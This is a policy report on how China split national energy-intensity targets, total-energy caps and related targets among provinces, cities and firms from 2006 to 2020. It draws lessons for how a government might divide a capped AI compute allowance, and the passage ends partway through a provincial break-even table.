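# How China divided energy caps and steel and coal capacity cuts, and what this implies for dividing a capped compute allowance

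## How Beijing hands national targets down to provinces and firms

Since 2006 the Chinese government has set national targets for energy use and split them among provinces, cities and large firms. Since 2016 it has split cuts in steel and coal capacity in much the same way. The energy programme is called dual control because it came to limit both energy intensity (energy used per unit of GDP) and total energy consumption. Both programmes depend on numerical targets in a national plan, and on a hierarchy of governments that pass those targets down and grade the officials who receive them.

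China's experience with energy, steel and coal bears on artificial intelligence only by analogy, since China has no cap on computing power. In EUCLERA's English translation of the current plan, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the chapter on computing power is about strengthening supply, and none of the 20 headline indicators limits it. But a government that did set a compute allowance, a fixed national amount of AI computing power, would have to divide it among regions, firms and research users, who would know far more about their own needs than the planner and would have reason to overstate them. Chinese planners have faced a version of that problem for twenty years in energy and for ten in steel and coal.

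### The Five-Year Plan and its two kinds of target

China's Five-Year Plan sets out what the state intends to do in the economy and society over the next five years. Li (2026) counts fourteen such plans since 1953 in *关于《中华人民共和国国家发展规划法（草案）》的说明*, the official explanation of a new planning law. The Communist Party's Central Committee issues recommendations, the State Council (the cabinet) drafts the plan, and the National People's Congress (the legislature) approves it. The Congress approved the 15th plan, for 2026–2030, on 12 March 2026 (Harris 2026, *Plenums and Plans in China*).

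The planning law took effect the same day. It mostly turns existing practice into statute, but its wording on local plans became firmer during drafting. *Law on National Development Plans* (Wei, 2026) prints the final text beside three earlier drafts. The first draft only told provinces and lower governments to follow similar procedures. Under Article 36 of the final text, every province must send its draft plan to the national planner for alignment with the national plan, and local plans down to the county must fit the plan of the level above. Article 23 requires the State Council to break the main five-year indicators into yearly targets.

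The state holds officials answerable for meeting a plan's binding targets. Expected targets ("anticipatory" in the EUCLERA translation) describe where the government thinks the economy should go. Eight of the 15th plan's 20 indicators are binding, including a 17 percent cut in carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP. GDP growth is an expected target. Under the plan's last chapter, governments must break binding indicators down and assign responsibility for them, but need only create favourable conditions for the rest.

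In practice, local officials have long treated growth targets as mandatory, whatever their label. Kostka and Goron (2020), in *Allocation of Environmental Targets in China*, compared growth targets for 2016–2020 and found that they rose at each lower level of government, from 6.5 percent a year for the country to 8.5 percent for Hunan province, 9 percent for the Hunan city of Chenzhou, and 10.5 percent for Rucheng, a county in Chenzhou. Local officials therefore received binding energy targets when they were already committed to more growth than Beijing had asked for. Meanwhile, the number of binding environmental targets rose from five in the 11th plan to nine in the 12th and twelve in the 13th.

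### Which ministry controls what

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planner, drafts the details of the Five-Year Plan with other ministries. It also divides the national energy targets among provincial governments, as Dialogue Earth's *Can controlling energy use drive China's green transition* describes. The NDRC reports to the legislature on the results. In March 2026 it submitted its *Report on the Implementation of the 2025 Plan*, which also proposed the draft plan for the year ahead.

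The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees manufacturing and writes the rules on steel capacity, including those on capacity swaps, under which a firm may build a new plant only if old capacity closes. A steel mill can therefore be subject to both an energy target that began at the NDRC, which covers the energy it uses, and an MIIT capacity rule, which covers the equipment it owns.

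### From province to county to firm

Mainland China has 31 provincial-level governments. Below them are cities (which usually include large stretches of countryside), then counties and urban districts, then townships. Kostka and Goron explain that the government at each level decides how to divide its share of a target among the governments beneath it and the state-owned enterprises it supervises. For example, Beijing sets the target for Shandong province, and Shandong then sets the target for its capital, Jinan.

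Shandong and Jinan used that freedom to set uniform targets in 2011–2015. The province told each of its cities to cut energy intensity by 17 percent. Jinan then gave the same target to all ten of its counties and districts, whether urban or rural, and made no exception for its industrial development zone. In the next plan period, the city varied the targets slightly, from 16 to 18 percent, and gave the industrial zone a lower target of 14 percent.

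Counties had some freedom over timing too. One county in Hunan set itself a cut of 3.43 percent every year, which compounds to 16 percent over five years. A neighbouring county started at 5 percent and let the yearly target fall to 3.5 percent, because its officials expected the easy savings to run out. Most county bureaus in the study did not pass energy targets on to townships.

Targets can also increase as governments pass them down. Chenzhou had to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 8 percent in 2011–2015, and it asked two of its districts for cuts of 8.7 and 10 percent. For 2016–2020, the city's target was 13 percent, and it gave the same districts targets of 30 and 25 percent. Kostka and Goron interpret the surplus as insurance that lets the city report success to the province even if one district fails. That seems right, but districts also differ in how much they can cut, which may explain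 part of the gap.

Firms are the last to receive targets, after provinces and cities. *Target Allocation for China's Provinces* (Ohshita and Price, 2011) describes the allocation of the national target for 2011–2015, a 16 percent cut in energy intensity, to provinces, cities, sectors and enterprises. According to Jin et al. (2013), the carbon target in the same five-year plan was mandatory for local governments and enterprises. A large steelmaker may therefore have its own target and also count towards its city's target.

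Li, Zhao and colleagues argue that no one can split a national intensity target completely among local governments, sectors and enterprises, so the shares need not add up to the national target. Some energy use always falls outside every share, while lower governments face pressure to deliver more than their own jurisdictions can account for.

The information passed back up is even weaker, because governments have relied mostly on firms' own reports for local energy data. The director of a municipal economic bureau in Chenzhou told Kostka and Goron that he could not verify those reports because he had neither detailed data on each enterprise nor benchmarks for each industry's energy use. At a municipal water bureau, the only official in charge of water management had no time to visit enterprises. These accounts come from a small and rather old sample of 58 interviews in three cities in 2012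 and two more in 2019, and monitoring has improved since. But they describe officials who had to divide the targets, and planners in Beijing were even further removed from the firms.

### Grading officials

Local leaders care about these targets because of the target responsibility system, under which superiors grade officials once a year on the targets they assign them. The system dates from the 1980s, when growth was the main concern, and the government extended it to energy in 2006. Some targets carry a "veto" (*yipiao foujue*), so an official who misses one loses credit for good results elsewhere.

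The energy version scores provinces out of 100. Meeting the energy target is worth 40 points, and the rest are for measures such as investing in energy saving and promoting efficient technology. A province that scores below 60 fails and has a month to send the State Council a corrective plan.

Officials who miss their targets face financial sanctions, poorer career prospects and, for repeated failure, possible removal from office, according to Kostka and Goron. They stress that these sanctions are political and personal, whereas a Western government that misses an environmental target would more typically face legal consequences. A governor's superiors can decide his punishment without a court finding that he broke a rule.

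The 2026 planning law leaves this arrangement in place. Article 34 makes a plan's results an "important reference" for judging how well regions and departments have done their jobs. Article 35 makes officials legally liable for abuse of power, neglect of duty and malpractice in planning work, but it does not list missing a target as a ground for liability.

Jin et al. name the Party's overall control of personnel as one of the conditions that made this system possible, alongside the centre's authority over provincial governments and the binding force of the national plan. Relying on control of personnel suggests a limit, because the owner of a private steel mill holds no office that a superior can take away. Pressure on the mill has to come through the local official, whom a superior can remove. Kostka and Goron write that when a deadline is close, that official may cut off companies' electricity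 or order factories to stop. This report calls such an indiscriminate cut (*yi dao qie* in Chinese) a blanket shutdown.

It is much less certain than the rhetoric implies how often the veto ends a career. Since 2014 the NDRC has published only overall scores for the provinces, with loose grades such as "complete" and "basically complete". Hainan was graded "complete" in 2015, although it had met only 23 percent of its target by 2013, the last year with published figures. Xinjiang was graded "basically complete" even though its energy intensity rose during 2011–2015. Kostka and Goron infer that provinces and the centre reached accommodations behind the scenes. This is probably the best explanation, but it can't be confirmed without the underlying data.

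### Ratios, flows and stocks

China has tried limiting ratios, such as energy per unit of GDP; flows, such as the energy a province uses or the steel it makes in a year; and stocks, meaning the furnaces or mines that exist. Each kind of limit can be evaded in different ways.

An invented steel town illustrates the difference between total energy consumption and energy intensity. The town produces 10 billion yuan of GDP a year. Its total energy consumption is 1 million tonnes of coal equivalent (Mtce), against roughly 4,360 Mtce for the whole country in 2016. China uses the tonne of coal equivalent (tce) to add up different fuels; a tonne of crude oil counts as about 1.43 tce. The town's energy intensity is 1 tce per 10,000 yuan of GDP.

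The town has one mill with two furnaces, each officially registered at 1 million tonnes of steel a year. One furnace is running and the other is cold. The mill's nominal capacity, the yearly output it is registered for regardless of what it produces, is 2 million tonnes. Its idle capacity, the registered capacity not in use, is 1 million tonnes. Its actual output is also 1 million tonnes.

Suppose first that the province wants the town's energy intensity down by 20 percent in five years. Energy use equals intensity times GDP. If the town's economy grows by half in that time, it may use 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 Mtce, a fifth more than before, and still meet the target in full. Kostka and Goron found that intensity targets encouraged local leaders to speed up and diversify growth, which improves the ratio, rather than make existing industry more efficient. Intensity targets also depend on honest reporting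 of both energy use and GDP, and local governments had their own reasons to overstate GDP.

A limit on annual energy use prevents that. If the province allows the town 1.1 Mtce in the final year, that limit holds whatever happens to GDP. The extra 0.1 Mtce over the base year is the town's energy increment, the amount by which its annual energy use may grow over the plan period. However, the planner has to forecast growth correctly. If steel demand is stronger than expected, the town may find in the autumn that it has nearly used up its energy allowance for the year, and the quickest remedy by then is to switch things off.

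If the province limits a stock, it might order the town to close one of its two furnaces. This is the easiest limit to check, because an inspector can see whether a furnace is still standing without annual accounts. But the mill's owner will choose to close the idle one. Nominal capacity then falls by half, while the mill goes on making 1 million tonnes of steel with the same energy as before.

A province and its firms may also face different kinds of limit. Beijing added absolute limits on energy consumption to its older intensity targets, but Kostka and Goron heard in Jiangsu in 2019 that local governments still relied on industry for most of the reduction, and that industry's targets were still ratios of energy use to output. A factory could therefore meet its own target while expanding quickly enough to push its county over the absolute limit.

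## 2006–2015: energy-intensity targets settled by bargaining

China set a binding target to cut energy intensity by about 20 percent over 2006–2010. The provinces started from very different positions. In July 2006 the government published a ranking in which Ningxia, a north-western region dependent on metals and other heavy industry, used 4.14 tonnes of coal equivalent (tce) per 10,000 yuan of GDP, against a national average of 1.22. Zhou Dadi, the head of the NDRC's Energy Research Institute, told China Daily (2006) that superiors would now judge officials on energy saved as well as on growth.

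### How the provinces got their first targets

The planners divided the 20 percent target among the provinces quickly and with little analysis. In *Target Allocation Methodology for China's Provinces*, Ohshita, Price and Tian (2011) describe how the central government asked each province to propose a target, negotiated, and sent the results to the State Council for approval. According to Kostka and Goron, 15 provinces proposed exactly 20 percent, 12 proposed less and four proposed more. The NDRC asked the 12 provinces below 20 percent to match the national target or at least move closer to it. After another round of talks, all of them except Tibet had raised their proposed targets.

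The final list, printed in Ohshita et al., gives 20 provinces a target of 20 percent, four a higher target and seven a lower one. If the provinces that opened at 20 percent or more kept their opening figures, five of those that opened lower rose to 20 percent. Six others rose only part of the way: Qinghai and Yunnan to 17 percent, Guangdong and Fujian to 16, Guangxi to 15 and Hainan to 12. Tibet also ended at 12.

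It is hard to find a rule that explains these targets. Guangdong and the city of Beijing had almost the same energy intensity in 2005, at 0.79 and 0.80 tce per 10,000 yuan, but Guangdong's target was 16 percent and Beijing's was 20. Ningxia used five times as much energy per yuan as either, and its target was also 20 percent. Guizhou, the poorest province, accepted 20 percent, while much richer Fujian got 16. The most likely explanation is that provinces won lower targets by opening low and holding out, but the opening offers survive only as totals, so no one can check this province by province.

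At the other end, Jilin had a target of 30 percent, Shanxi and Inner Mongolia 25, and Shandong 22. Slides from Energy Foundation China (2006), dated November, listed Jilin among the very few provinces that planned to do more than the country as a whole. They criticized local governments for treating GDP growth as a hard target and energy saving as a soft one. A companion set from Energy Foundation China recommended different targets for different provinces, cities and counties, and said the 2006 goal was unlikely to be met.

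The NDRC also rushed the targets for firms. It gave one to each of the 1,000 largest energy users, which together had to save 100 Mtce by 2010. Ohshita and colleagues explain that the NDRC had no time to study what individual plants could save, so it looked at each firm's industry and, if known, the general level of its technology. They contrast this with Britain's Climate Change Agreements, for which the government first collected evidence on the savings available in each industry. British officials could therefore tell when an industry's offer was too low. The NDRC could see that an offer was below 20 percent, but had much less basis for judging whether 20 percent was easy or impossible.

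### The 2010 deadline

National energy intensity rose by 0.8 percent in the first half of 2006, the first year of the targets, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué on National Energy Consumption for Unit GDP* (2006). The country missed its goal for the full year, as Beijing Review (2007) reported, and the central government signed agreements committing 30 provinces and several state-owned enterprises to their targets.

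Ohshita and colleagues counted nine provinces behind schedule at the end of 2009, with a year to go. Xinjiang had reported a 9 percent cut in energy intensity against a target of 20, Qinghai 11 against 17, and Hainan 7 against 12. These figures slightly overstated the cuts, because the official method added up the yearly percentages. Four yearly cuts of 5 percent add up to 20, but they lower energy intensity by only 18.5 percent. Meanwhile, much of the government's economic stimulus had gone into construction and heavy industry, which pushed energy intensity up.

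Jilin and Shanxi then asked for lower targets, and in 2010 the government lowered theirs and Inner Mongolia's to 22 percent. Jilin had reported a cut of 19 percent by then, so it would have needed another 11 points in a single year to reach its original target of 30 percent. The government did not raise any other province's target to compensate. The simple average of the 31 targets fell from 19.6 to 19.1 percent, though this is only a rough guide because provinces differ in size. Such concessions are easy with intensity targets because lowering Jilin's target takes nothing away from its neighbours.

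Other provinces tried to meet the deadline by forcing more small, inefficient plants to close, and some imposed rolling blackouts. Ohshita and colleagues mention the blackouts briefly, without places or dates, so it's hard to say how many factories and homes lost power. Local governments did the same again in 2021.

A blackout lowers energy use at once, but it also lowers output, so it improves energy intensity only if the plants it shuts down use more energy per yuan of output than the local average. Steelworks and cement kilns usually do. Cutting power to homes also improves the ratio, since household energy use produces no GDP. An official who was short of his target in autumn 2010 therefore had a reason to switch off heavy industry and households first.

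Falsifying the figures was less disruptive. Kostka and Goron report that in July 2010 the director of a county planning bureau in Shanxi complained to an interviewer that his energy target was out of reach however hard he worked, and that he had no choice but to play with the numbers.

Officially, national energy intensity fell 19.1 percent. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué on the Achievements of Energy Conservation Targets by Region* (2011) declared the binding target met, but Kostka and Goron list it as missed. The disagreement hardly matters because the shortfall is small.

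The provincial results are harder to accept. Shanghai Daily's *Mission completed* reported the government's claim that every province had accomplished its task. But Xinjiang had managed 8.9 percent instead of 20, and Kostka and Goron found that the government had simply removed it from the final evaluation. (The figure is so close to Xinjiang's reported progress up to 2009 that it may leave out the last year, but one more year could not have closed the gap.)

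Total energy use, which the target did not limit, grew by 6.6 percent a year, or about 38 percent over the five years. Energy intensity fell only because GDP grew faster, at 11.2 percent a year.

### The Berkeley method

Before the 12th plan, for 2011–2015, several groups tried to find a sounder basis for dividing the target among provinces. Some provinces hired their own experts. Henan's planners, for example, worked with Zhengzhou University to recommend a target and defend it. The most detailed public proposal came from Ohshita and Price, of the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, and Tian, of the NDRC's Energy Research Institute. They adapted a method that the European Union had used to divide its Kyoto Protocol target for greenhouse gases among its member states.

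Ohshita and colleagues began with the country as a whole. They assumed another national cut of 20 percent and GDP growth of 8.5 percent a year, which would make the economy about 50 percent larger by 2015. Energy use could then rise by only 20 percent, from 2,987 to 3,593 Mtce. They divided each province's energy use into industry, households and everything else (transport, services and farming), gave each part a growth rate, and adjusted the rates until the provinces added up to the national total. A province's target followed from the projections:

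target cut = 1 − (energy use in 2015 ÷ energy use in 2010) ÷ (GDP in 2015 ÷ GDP in 2010)

For industry, they sorted provinces into three groups by how quickly their industrial energy use had been growing, and allowed them underlying growth of 9.0, 7.8 or 6.5 percent a year. They then sorted the provinces again by industrial energy intensity and subtracted a yearly saving of 6.5 percent for the most energy-intensive group, 5.5 for the middle group and 5.0 for the least. Sichuan was in the middle group both times, so its industry could use 7.8 − 5.5 = 2.3 percent more energy each year. Guizhou was in the same growth group but in the most energy-intensive group, so its industry could use 7.8 − 6.5 = 1.3 percent more.

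Household energy use per person was to converge, after an adjustment for weather, on Japan's 2005 level of 562 kilograms of coal equivalent by 2050, according to the main text, although the summary gives 2030. For other energy use, the method combined past growth with an extra allowance of up to 2 percentage points a year for poorer provinces, to help them develop services instead of heavy industry.

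The method has no explicit weights. Each part counts according to its share of a province's energy use, so the result depends mainly on industry, which used 71 percent of the country's energy in 2007 and 85 percent of Ningxia's.

This was the first of three main scenarios. The second left out past trends and assumed the same underlying growth for every province before subtracting the savings. The third left out saving potential and based the growth of industrial energy use on GDP per person, at 4 percent a year for poor provinces, 3 for middle-income ones and 2 for rich ones. When the government announced a national target of 16 percent in March 2011, Ohshita and Price recalculated all three. The table compares some of their results with the targets the government adopted, as listed in the NDRC's *12th FYP period Energy-saving target and results by province* (2016).

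| Province | Past growth and saving potential | Equal growth and saving potential | GDP per person | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guangdong | 14% | 15% | 18% | 18% |
| Jiangsu | 17% | 16% | 20% | 18% |
| Shandong | 17% | 16% | 19% | 17% |
| Shanxi | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Sichuan | 14% | 13% | 11% | 16% |
| Jiangxi | 10% | 10% | 7% | 16% |
| Inner Mongolia | 18% | 21% | 20% | 15% |
| Gansu | 17% | 15% | 9% | 15% |
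| Ningxia | 19% | 21% | 16% | 15% |
| Qinghai | 17% | 18% | 14% | 10% |
| Hainan | 5% | 6% | 6% | 10% |

The targets depend heavily on the scenario. Gansu should cut its energy intensity by 17 percent if savings ought to come from wherever industry is least efficient, but by only 9 percent if poor provinces deserve more room to grow. The same change raises Guangdong's target from 14 to 18 percent. The planner still has to decide which principle is right, but with a formula like this the planner must choose openly, and a province can then check whether the planner applied the same principle to everyone.

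The data were also weaker than the decimals suggest. Ohshita and her colleagues wanted to measure saving potential physically, for example as energy per tonne of steel, but they found figures for every province only for cement, so they used energy per yuan of industrial output instead. When they tried both measures on cement, 13 of the 31 provinces fell into a different group (high, medium or low intensity) depending on the measure. They also assumed the same GDP growth in every province, because provincial growth had fluctuated too often to predict. When they let growth differ between provinces in additional scenarios, the targets varied very widely.

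### Five groups

The NDRC chose something simpler. It put the provinces into five groups and circulated the draft to local planners for comment before the government had announced the national target:

- 18 percent: Tianjin, Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Guangdong
- 17 percent: Beijing, Hebei, Liaoning and Shandong
- 16 percent: Shanxi, Jilin, Heilongjiang, Anhui, Fujian, Jiangxi, Henan, Hubei, Hunan, Chongqing, Sichuan and Shaanxi
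- 15 percent: Inner Mongolia, Guangxi, Guizhou, Yunnan, Gansu and Ningxia
- 10 percent: Hainan, Tibet, Qinghai and Xinjiang

Twenty-two of the 31 provinces had targets within one percentage point of the national 16 percent. Ohshita and Price thought such a narrow range was easier to agree on politically but reflected the differences between provinces less well. In March 2011 the NDRC acknowledged that the targets came from "extensive negotiations". Most of that bargaining must have taken place before the draft, because every province's final target is the same as its draft target.

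The government did not explain how it had chosen the groups. A news report cited by Ohshita and Price attributed them to each province's level of economic development. This partly fits, since all five provinces with an 18 percent target are on the coast and comparatively rich. But Inner Mongolia had a higher GDP per person than Hebei and a lower target, and Guizhou's target was five points higher than Xinjiang's even though its GDP per person was less than half as high. Ohshita and Price found no single indicator that accounted for the list. They suggested that Inner Mongolia's target might have been lower because planners wanted to keep a place for heavy industry in provinces with a lot of coal.

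No one showed that the provincial targets would add up to a 16 percent cut in national energy intensity. Sixteen provinces planned to grow by more than 10 percent a year, while the national growth target was 7 percent. Kostka and Goron cite a calculation that national energy intensity would fall by only 14.9 percent if the provinces hit their own growth targets.

### East against west

The negotiations reflected a dispute over who should bear the cost. Central and western provinces wanted the east to go first, arguing that the coast had grown rich on their cheap energy and labour and that it was now the interior's turn to develop. Eastern provinces replied that they were already efficient and that saving the same amount of energy would cost less inland.

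Both sides had evidence for their arguments. The Development Research Center of the State Council (2009), a government research institute, attributed the wide gaps in energy intensity to differences in natural resources and industrial structure. A province with coal mines and smelters will use more energy per yuan of output than one with banks and electronics factories, however well it runs them. This supports the west's complaint about blame. It also supports the east's point about cost if some of the inland plants are old and wasteful as well as energy-intensive.

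Some provinces also disputed who should be responsible for energy used to make goods sold elsewhere. Shandong pointed out that half of the 14 million tonnes of fertiliser it produced each year went to other provinces. Inner Mongolia and others proposed counting emissions where people consume the goods. This would have shifted part of the burden to the richer coast, but would have required planners to track trade between provinces. The NDRC kept its targets on energy used within each province.

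Public lobbying had mixed results. In December 2010 Guangdong wrote to the central government that its energy intensity was already 60 percent of the national average, though Ohshita and her colleagues' estimates put it nearer 70 percent. Guangdong's target had been four points below the national target in the 11th plan, and in the 12th it was two points above. Ningxia asked for a cut of 2.1 percent and was given 15 percent. Inner Mongolia, which asked the planners to take its heavy industry into account, did better. Its target was also 15 percent, but the Berkeley scenarios had implied 18 to 21 percent.

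The same dispute came up within provinces. At a 2012 meeting in Weifang, a city in Shandong, leaders from industrial Shouguang argued that their large industrial base entitled them to a lower target. Leaders from Fangzi, which was mainly agricultural, answered that they had so little industry that they could save hardly any energy, and that they had little chance of attracting efficient new firms. The committee settled on targets that barely differed.

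### What bargaining revealed and what it hid

Kostka and Goron see near-uniform targets as the norm below the provincial level too. Jiangsu gave most of its cities targets of 17 or 18 percent, but gave Lianyungang and Suqian 10 percent. For 2016–2020, Shandong gave the poor inland city of Heze a target of 17 percent and coastal Qingdao 16 percent, although Qingdao's GDP per person was five times as high. Equal percentages are easy to defend even when they are much harder for some places to meet. Kostka and Goron attribute the near-uniform targets to a lack of data and to officials' wish to avoid quarrels among their subordinates.

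Sulphur dioxide targets in Chenzhou were inflated as they were passed down, but energy-intensity targets were inflated only in some places. In the 12th plan, Hunan had a target of 16 percent, its city of Chenzhou had 18, and Zixing, a district of Chenzhou, had 22. In Shandong, the province and the city of Weifang both had 17 percent, while Weifang's counties of Fangzi and Zhucheng had 16.5 and 14.5. Jiangsu is unclear because the figures for its provincial target differ. Yancheng city had 17 percent and Dafeng county had 18, which are both higher than the province's target if that was 16 percent, but not if it was 18, as the NDRC lists it.

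There is stronger evidence that provinces kept their first proposals low because they expected the NDRC to push them up, and that the NDRC held something back because it expected them to resist. Officials in Hunan said in 2012 that some local governments had deliberately set targets below what they could achieve, to leave easy savings for the next plan. Governments that did well expected harder targets in the next plan, which officials called "whipping the fast and hard-working cattle" (*bian da kuai niu*).

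The provincial record fits that complaint. Among provinces with published figures, Xinjiang, Hainan and Qinghai were the furthest behind their targets (as revised in 2010) in 2009, and all three received the lowest target, 10 percent, in the next plan. Beijing and Tianjin had already passed their 11th-plan targets by 2009 and were given 17 and 18 percent. Wealth and location may explain some of these differences. Even so, officials would not have concluded from these targets that exceeding one brought a benefit.

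The results for 2011–2015 also suggest that many provinces could have met stricter targets. National energy intensity fell by about 18 percent against a target of 16 percent. The NDRC graded ten provinces as having exceeded their targets, including four of the five with an 18 percent target, and 20 as having met them. (Its bulletin also lists limits on the growth of energy use, which the government had added for 2014–2015.) Hunan reported a cut of 21 percent against a target of 16 percent. Hidden slack could explain these results, but so could generous bookkeeping or a shift away from heavy industry.

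Some reported cuts match their targets suspiciously well, though these figures are for pollution rather than energy. Kostka and Goron's appendix shows that Weifang had targets of 18.1 percent for sulphur dioxide and 17.9 percent for nitrogen oxides, and reported cuts of exactly those amounts. Zhucheng also matched its targets for both pollutants exactly. This could come from how local governments published the figures, but real emissions seldom match several targets to the decimal place.

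Heilmann and Melton (2013), whom Kostka and Goron cite, view bargaining more favourably. They argue that frequent consultation between levels of government improves planning because superiors learn about local conditions they would otherwise miss.

Three cases support this. After a company moved to Suxian district in Hunan in 2007, the district complained and had its target lowered from a 20 percent cut to 18 percent. It eventually reported a cut of only 7 percent, so the complaint had some basis. After a steelworks opened in the city of Rizhao in 2006, Shandong allowed the city's energy intensity to rise by 25.8 percent instead of requiring it to fall. Rucheng county published equal draft targets for its townships to "test the waters", then lowered some of them slightly after talking to township leaders.

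Local officials in Suxian and Rizhao were reporting something their superiors could check, because a new steelworks is visible and uses enough energy to change a city's figures. Planners most needed to know how much energy a county could save at a reasonable cost, which is much harder to observe. Local officials had good reason to understate it, because an honest answer could bring a higher target. Jilin offered a 30 percent cut, one and a half times the national figure, and had to ask for relief four years later, a risk the Hunan officials avoided by keeping savings in reserve.

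## 2014–2020: a cap on total energy use is added

Energy-intensity targets limited only the energy used per yuan of output, so a province could improve its figure while using more energy, as long as its economy grew faster than its energy use. When an energy-hungry plant moved from the coast to an inland province, the coastal province's intensity fell. The inland province's intensity could fall too, if the plant used less energy per yuan than the local average. Both provinces could then meet their targets while national energy use kept rising.

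### The first limits on total energy use

The government had announced national ceilings before, without much effect. A 2007 energy plan aimed to hold consumption to 2.7 billion tce in 2010, but the country used 3.61 billion. In January 2013 the NDRC set a ceiling of 4 billion tce for 2015 and said it would divide this among the provinces. The ceiling allowed 23 percent growth from 2010 consumption, then estimated at 3.25 billion tce. Statisticians later raised the 2010 figure to 3.61 billion, which reduced the allowed growth to 11 percent. Consumption in 2015 was about 4.3 billion tce.

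Researchers at the Development Research Center of the State Council had advised caution about a cap. They pointed out that economic growth, and therefore energy use, is hard to forecast, that Beijing and the provinces disagreed about how large the cap should be, and that local energy data were poor.

By then, the National Development and Reform Commission was already sending teams to the provinces to assess both energy saving and control of total energy consumption in 2013, according to its *2013 Energy-saving target and results by province* (2014). But the country was behind schedule. The State Council General Office's *国务院办公厅关于印发2014-2015年节能减排低碳发展行动方案的通知* (2014), an action plan for the last two years of the 12th Five-Year Plan, called the situation "very grim" and asked for energy intensity to be cut by 3.9 percent in each year.

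Beijing also limited how much each province's energy use could grow per year in 2014 and 2015, except in Tibet, which lacked data. The limits ranged from 2.2 percent for Shandong to 6.0 percent for Hainan, with Jiangsu at 2.5 percent, Guangdong at 2.9 and Qinghai at 5.1, according to the NDRC's bulletin on the 12th plan. Lan (2014), in *Energy, emissions goals appear cloudy for 2015*, reported that the limits let more than ten provinces add over 10 Mtce, and quoted a complaint that they were "too lax".

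It is hard to tell whether the limits had any effect. The bulletin has separate columns for the intensity target and the growth limit, but gives each province only one grade. A province graded "complete" may have kept to its growth limit, or it may have exceeded the limit and made up for it elsewhere in the assessment.

### The shares for 2016–2020

The State Council published the next set of provincial targets on 20 December 2016, when the first year of the 13th plan was almost over. In document 74 of 2016, it called for a 15 percent cut in national energy intensity by 2020 and a ceiling of 5 billion tce on energy use that year. A 2014 government strategy had proposed a ceiling of 4.8 billion. Pressure from the provinces may explain the extra 200 Mtce, although slower efficiency gains than planners had hoped for would have had the same effect.

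The intensity target was binding, but the cap on total energy use was only an "expected" target. Under document 74, the State Council would hold a provincial government formally accountable for missing its intensity target. A province that exceeded its cap could face public criticism, a summons to explain itself, and slower approval of new energy-intensive projects.

The intensity targets again put the provinces into five groups:

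- 17 percent: Beijing, Tianjin, Hebei, Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang, Shandong and Guangdong
- 16 percent: Anhui, Fujian, Jiangxi, Henan, Hubei, Hunan, Chongqing and Sichuan
- 15 percent: Shanxi, Liaoning, Jilin, Heilongjiang and Shaanxi
- 14 percent: Inner Mongolia, Guangxi, Guizhou, Yunnan, Gansu and Ningxia
- 10 percent: Hainan, Tibet, Qinghai and Xinjiang

These groups are largely the same as in the previous plan. The same four provinces are at 10 percent, and the six that had 15 percent before are now at 14. The main change was in the north-east and the coal belt, where Liaoning dropped from 17 to 15 percent and Shanxi, Jilin, Heilongjiang and Shaanxi dropped from 16 to 15.

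Each province's energy limit was set as an increase over its 2015 energy use, ranging from 6.6 Mtce for Hainan to 40.7 Mtce for Shandong. The order is nearly reversed when the increases are measured as a percentage of what each province already used. Hainan's use could grow by 34 percent, Ningxia's by 28 and Qinghai's by 27, but Shandong's by only 11 percent and Shanghai's by 9.

The State Council did not explain how it chose the increments. In the same document, notes under the tables for water and air pollutants explain that each province's share was linked to how much its water or air quality needed to improve. The only note under the energy table is that Tibet's data were missing.

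The 30 increments add up to 680 Mtce. The national ceiling allowed an increase of about 700 Mtce, so the planners had allocated almost all of it and kept perhaps 20 Mtce for Tibet and for mistakes. When the government lowered Jilin's intensity target in 2010, no other province lost anything. But after 2016, giving one province another 30 Mtce would have pushed the country over its ceiling unless Beijing reduced another province's allowance.

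The provincial totals fit the national figures less well than the increments do. The provinces' figures for 2015 add up to 4,473 Mtce, about 170 Mtce more than the national figure. If every province had used its full allowance, their 2020 figures would have added up to 5,153 Mtce, above the national ceiling. Dividing increments instead of totals let the planners work around this mismatch, but only if the errors in the provincial figures stayed about the same size.

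### How the two limits interact

Energy use equals energy intensity times GDP, so the growth of each over the plan period follows the same rule:

energy growth factor = GDP growth factor × (1 − intensity cut)

Jiangsu, a rich industrial province north of Shanghai, used 302.35 Mtce in 2015, for example. Its increment was 34.80 Mtce, so its ceiling for 2020 was 337.15 Mtce. This allowed growth of 11.5 percent over five years, or 2.2 percent a year. Its target for energy intensity was a 17 percent cut.

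If Jiangsu's economy grew by 5 percent a year, it would be 27.6 percent larger in 2020. If the province just met its intensity target, its energy use would grow by a factor of 1.059 (1.276 × 0.83), to about 320 Mtce. That is well below the ceiling, so the intensity target would be the stricter limit.

If Jiangsu's economy grew by 8 percent a year, it would be 46.9 percent larger after five years. The intensity target alone would then allow 369 Mtce, about 32 Mtce above the ceiling. To stay within the ceiling, Jiangsu would have to cut energy intensity by 24 percent instead of 17 percent.

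The two limits are equally strict when the GDP growth factor is 1.115 ÷ 0.83 = 1.343, or about 6.1 percent growth a year. The intensity target is the stricter limit when growth is slower than that, and the cap is stricter when growth is faster. The table gives the corresponding break-even rate for each province with data, calculated from the targets in document 74.

| Province | Intensity cut | Energy use in 2015 (Mtce) | Increment (Mtce) | Break-even GDP growth a year |
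|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 17% | 69 | 8.0 | 6.1% |
| Tianjin | 17% | 83 | 10.4 | 6.3% |
| Hebei | 17% | 294 | 33.9 | 6.1% |
| Shanghai | 17% | 114 | 9.7 | 5.5% |
| Jiangsu | 17% | 302 | 34.8 | 6.1% |
| Zhejiang | 17% | 196 | 23.8 | 6.2% |
| Shandong | 17% | 379 | 40.7 | 5.9% |
| Guangdong | 17% | 301 | 36.5 | 6.2% |
| Anhui | 16% | 123 | 18.7 | 6.5% |
| Fujian | 16% | 122 | 23.2 | 7.2% |
| Jiangxi | 16% | 84 | 15.1 | 7.0% |
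| Henan | 16% | 232 | 35.4 | 6.5% |
| Hubei | 16% | 164 | 25.0 | 6.5% |
| Hunan | 16% | 155 | 23.8 | 6.6% |
| Chongqing | 16% | 89 | 16.6 | 7.1% |
| Sichuan | 16% | 199 | 30.2 | 6.5% |
| Shanxi | 15% | 194 | 30.1 | 6.3% |
| Liaoning | 15% | 217 | 35.5 | 6.5% |
| Jilin | 15% | 81 | 13.6 | 6.5% |
| Heilongjiang | 15% | 121 | 18.8 | 6.3% |
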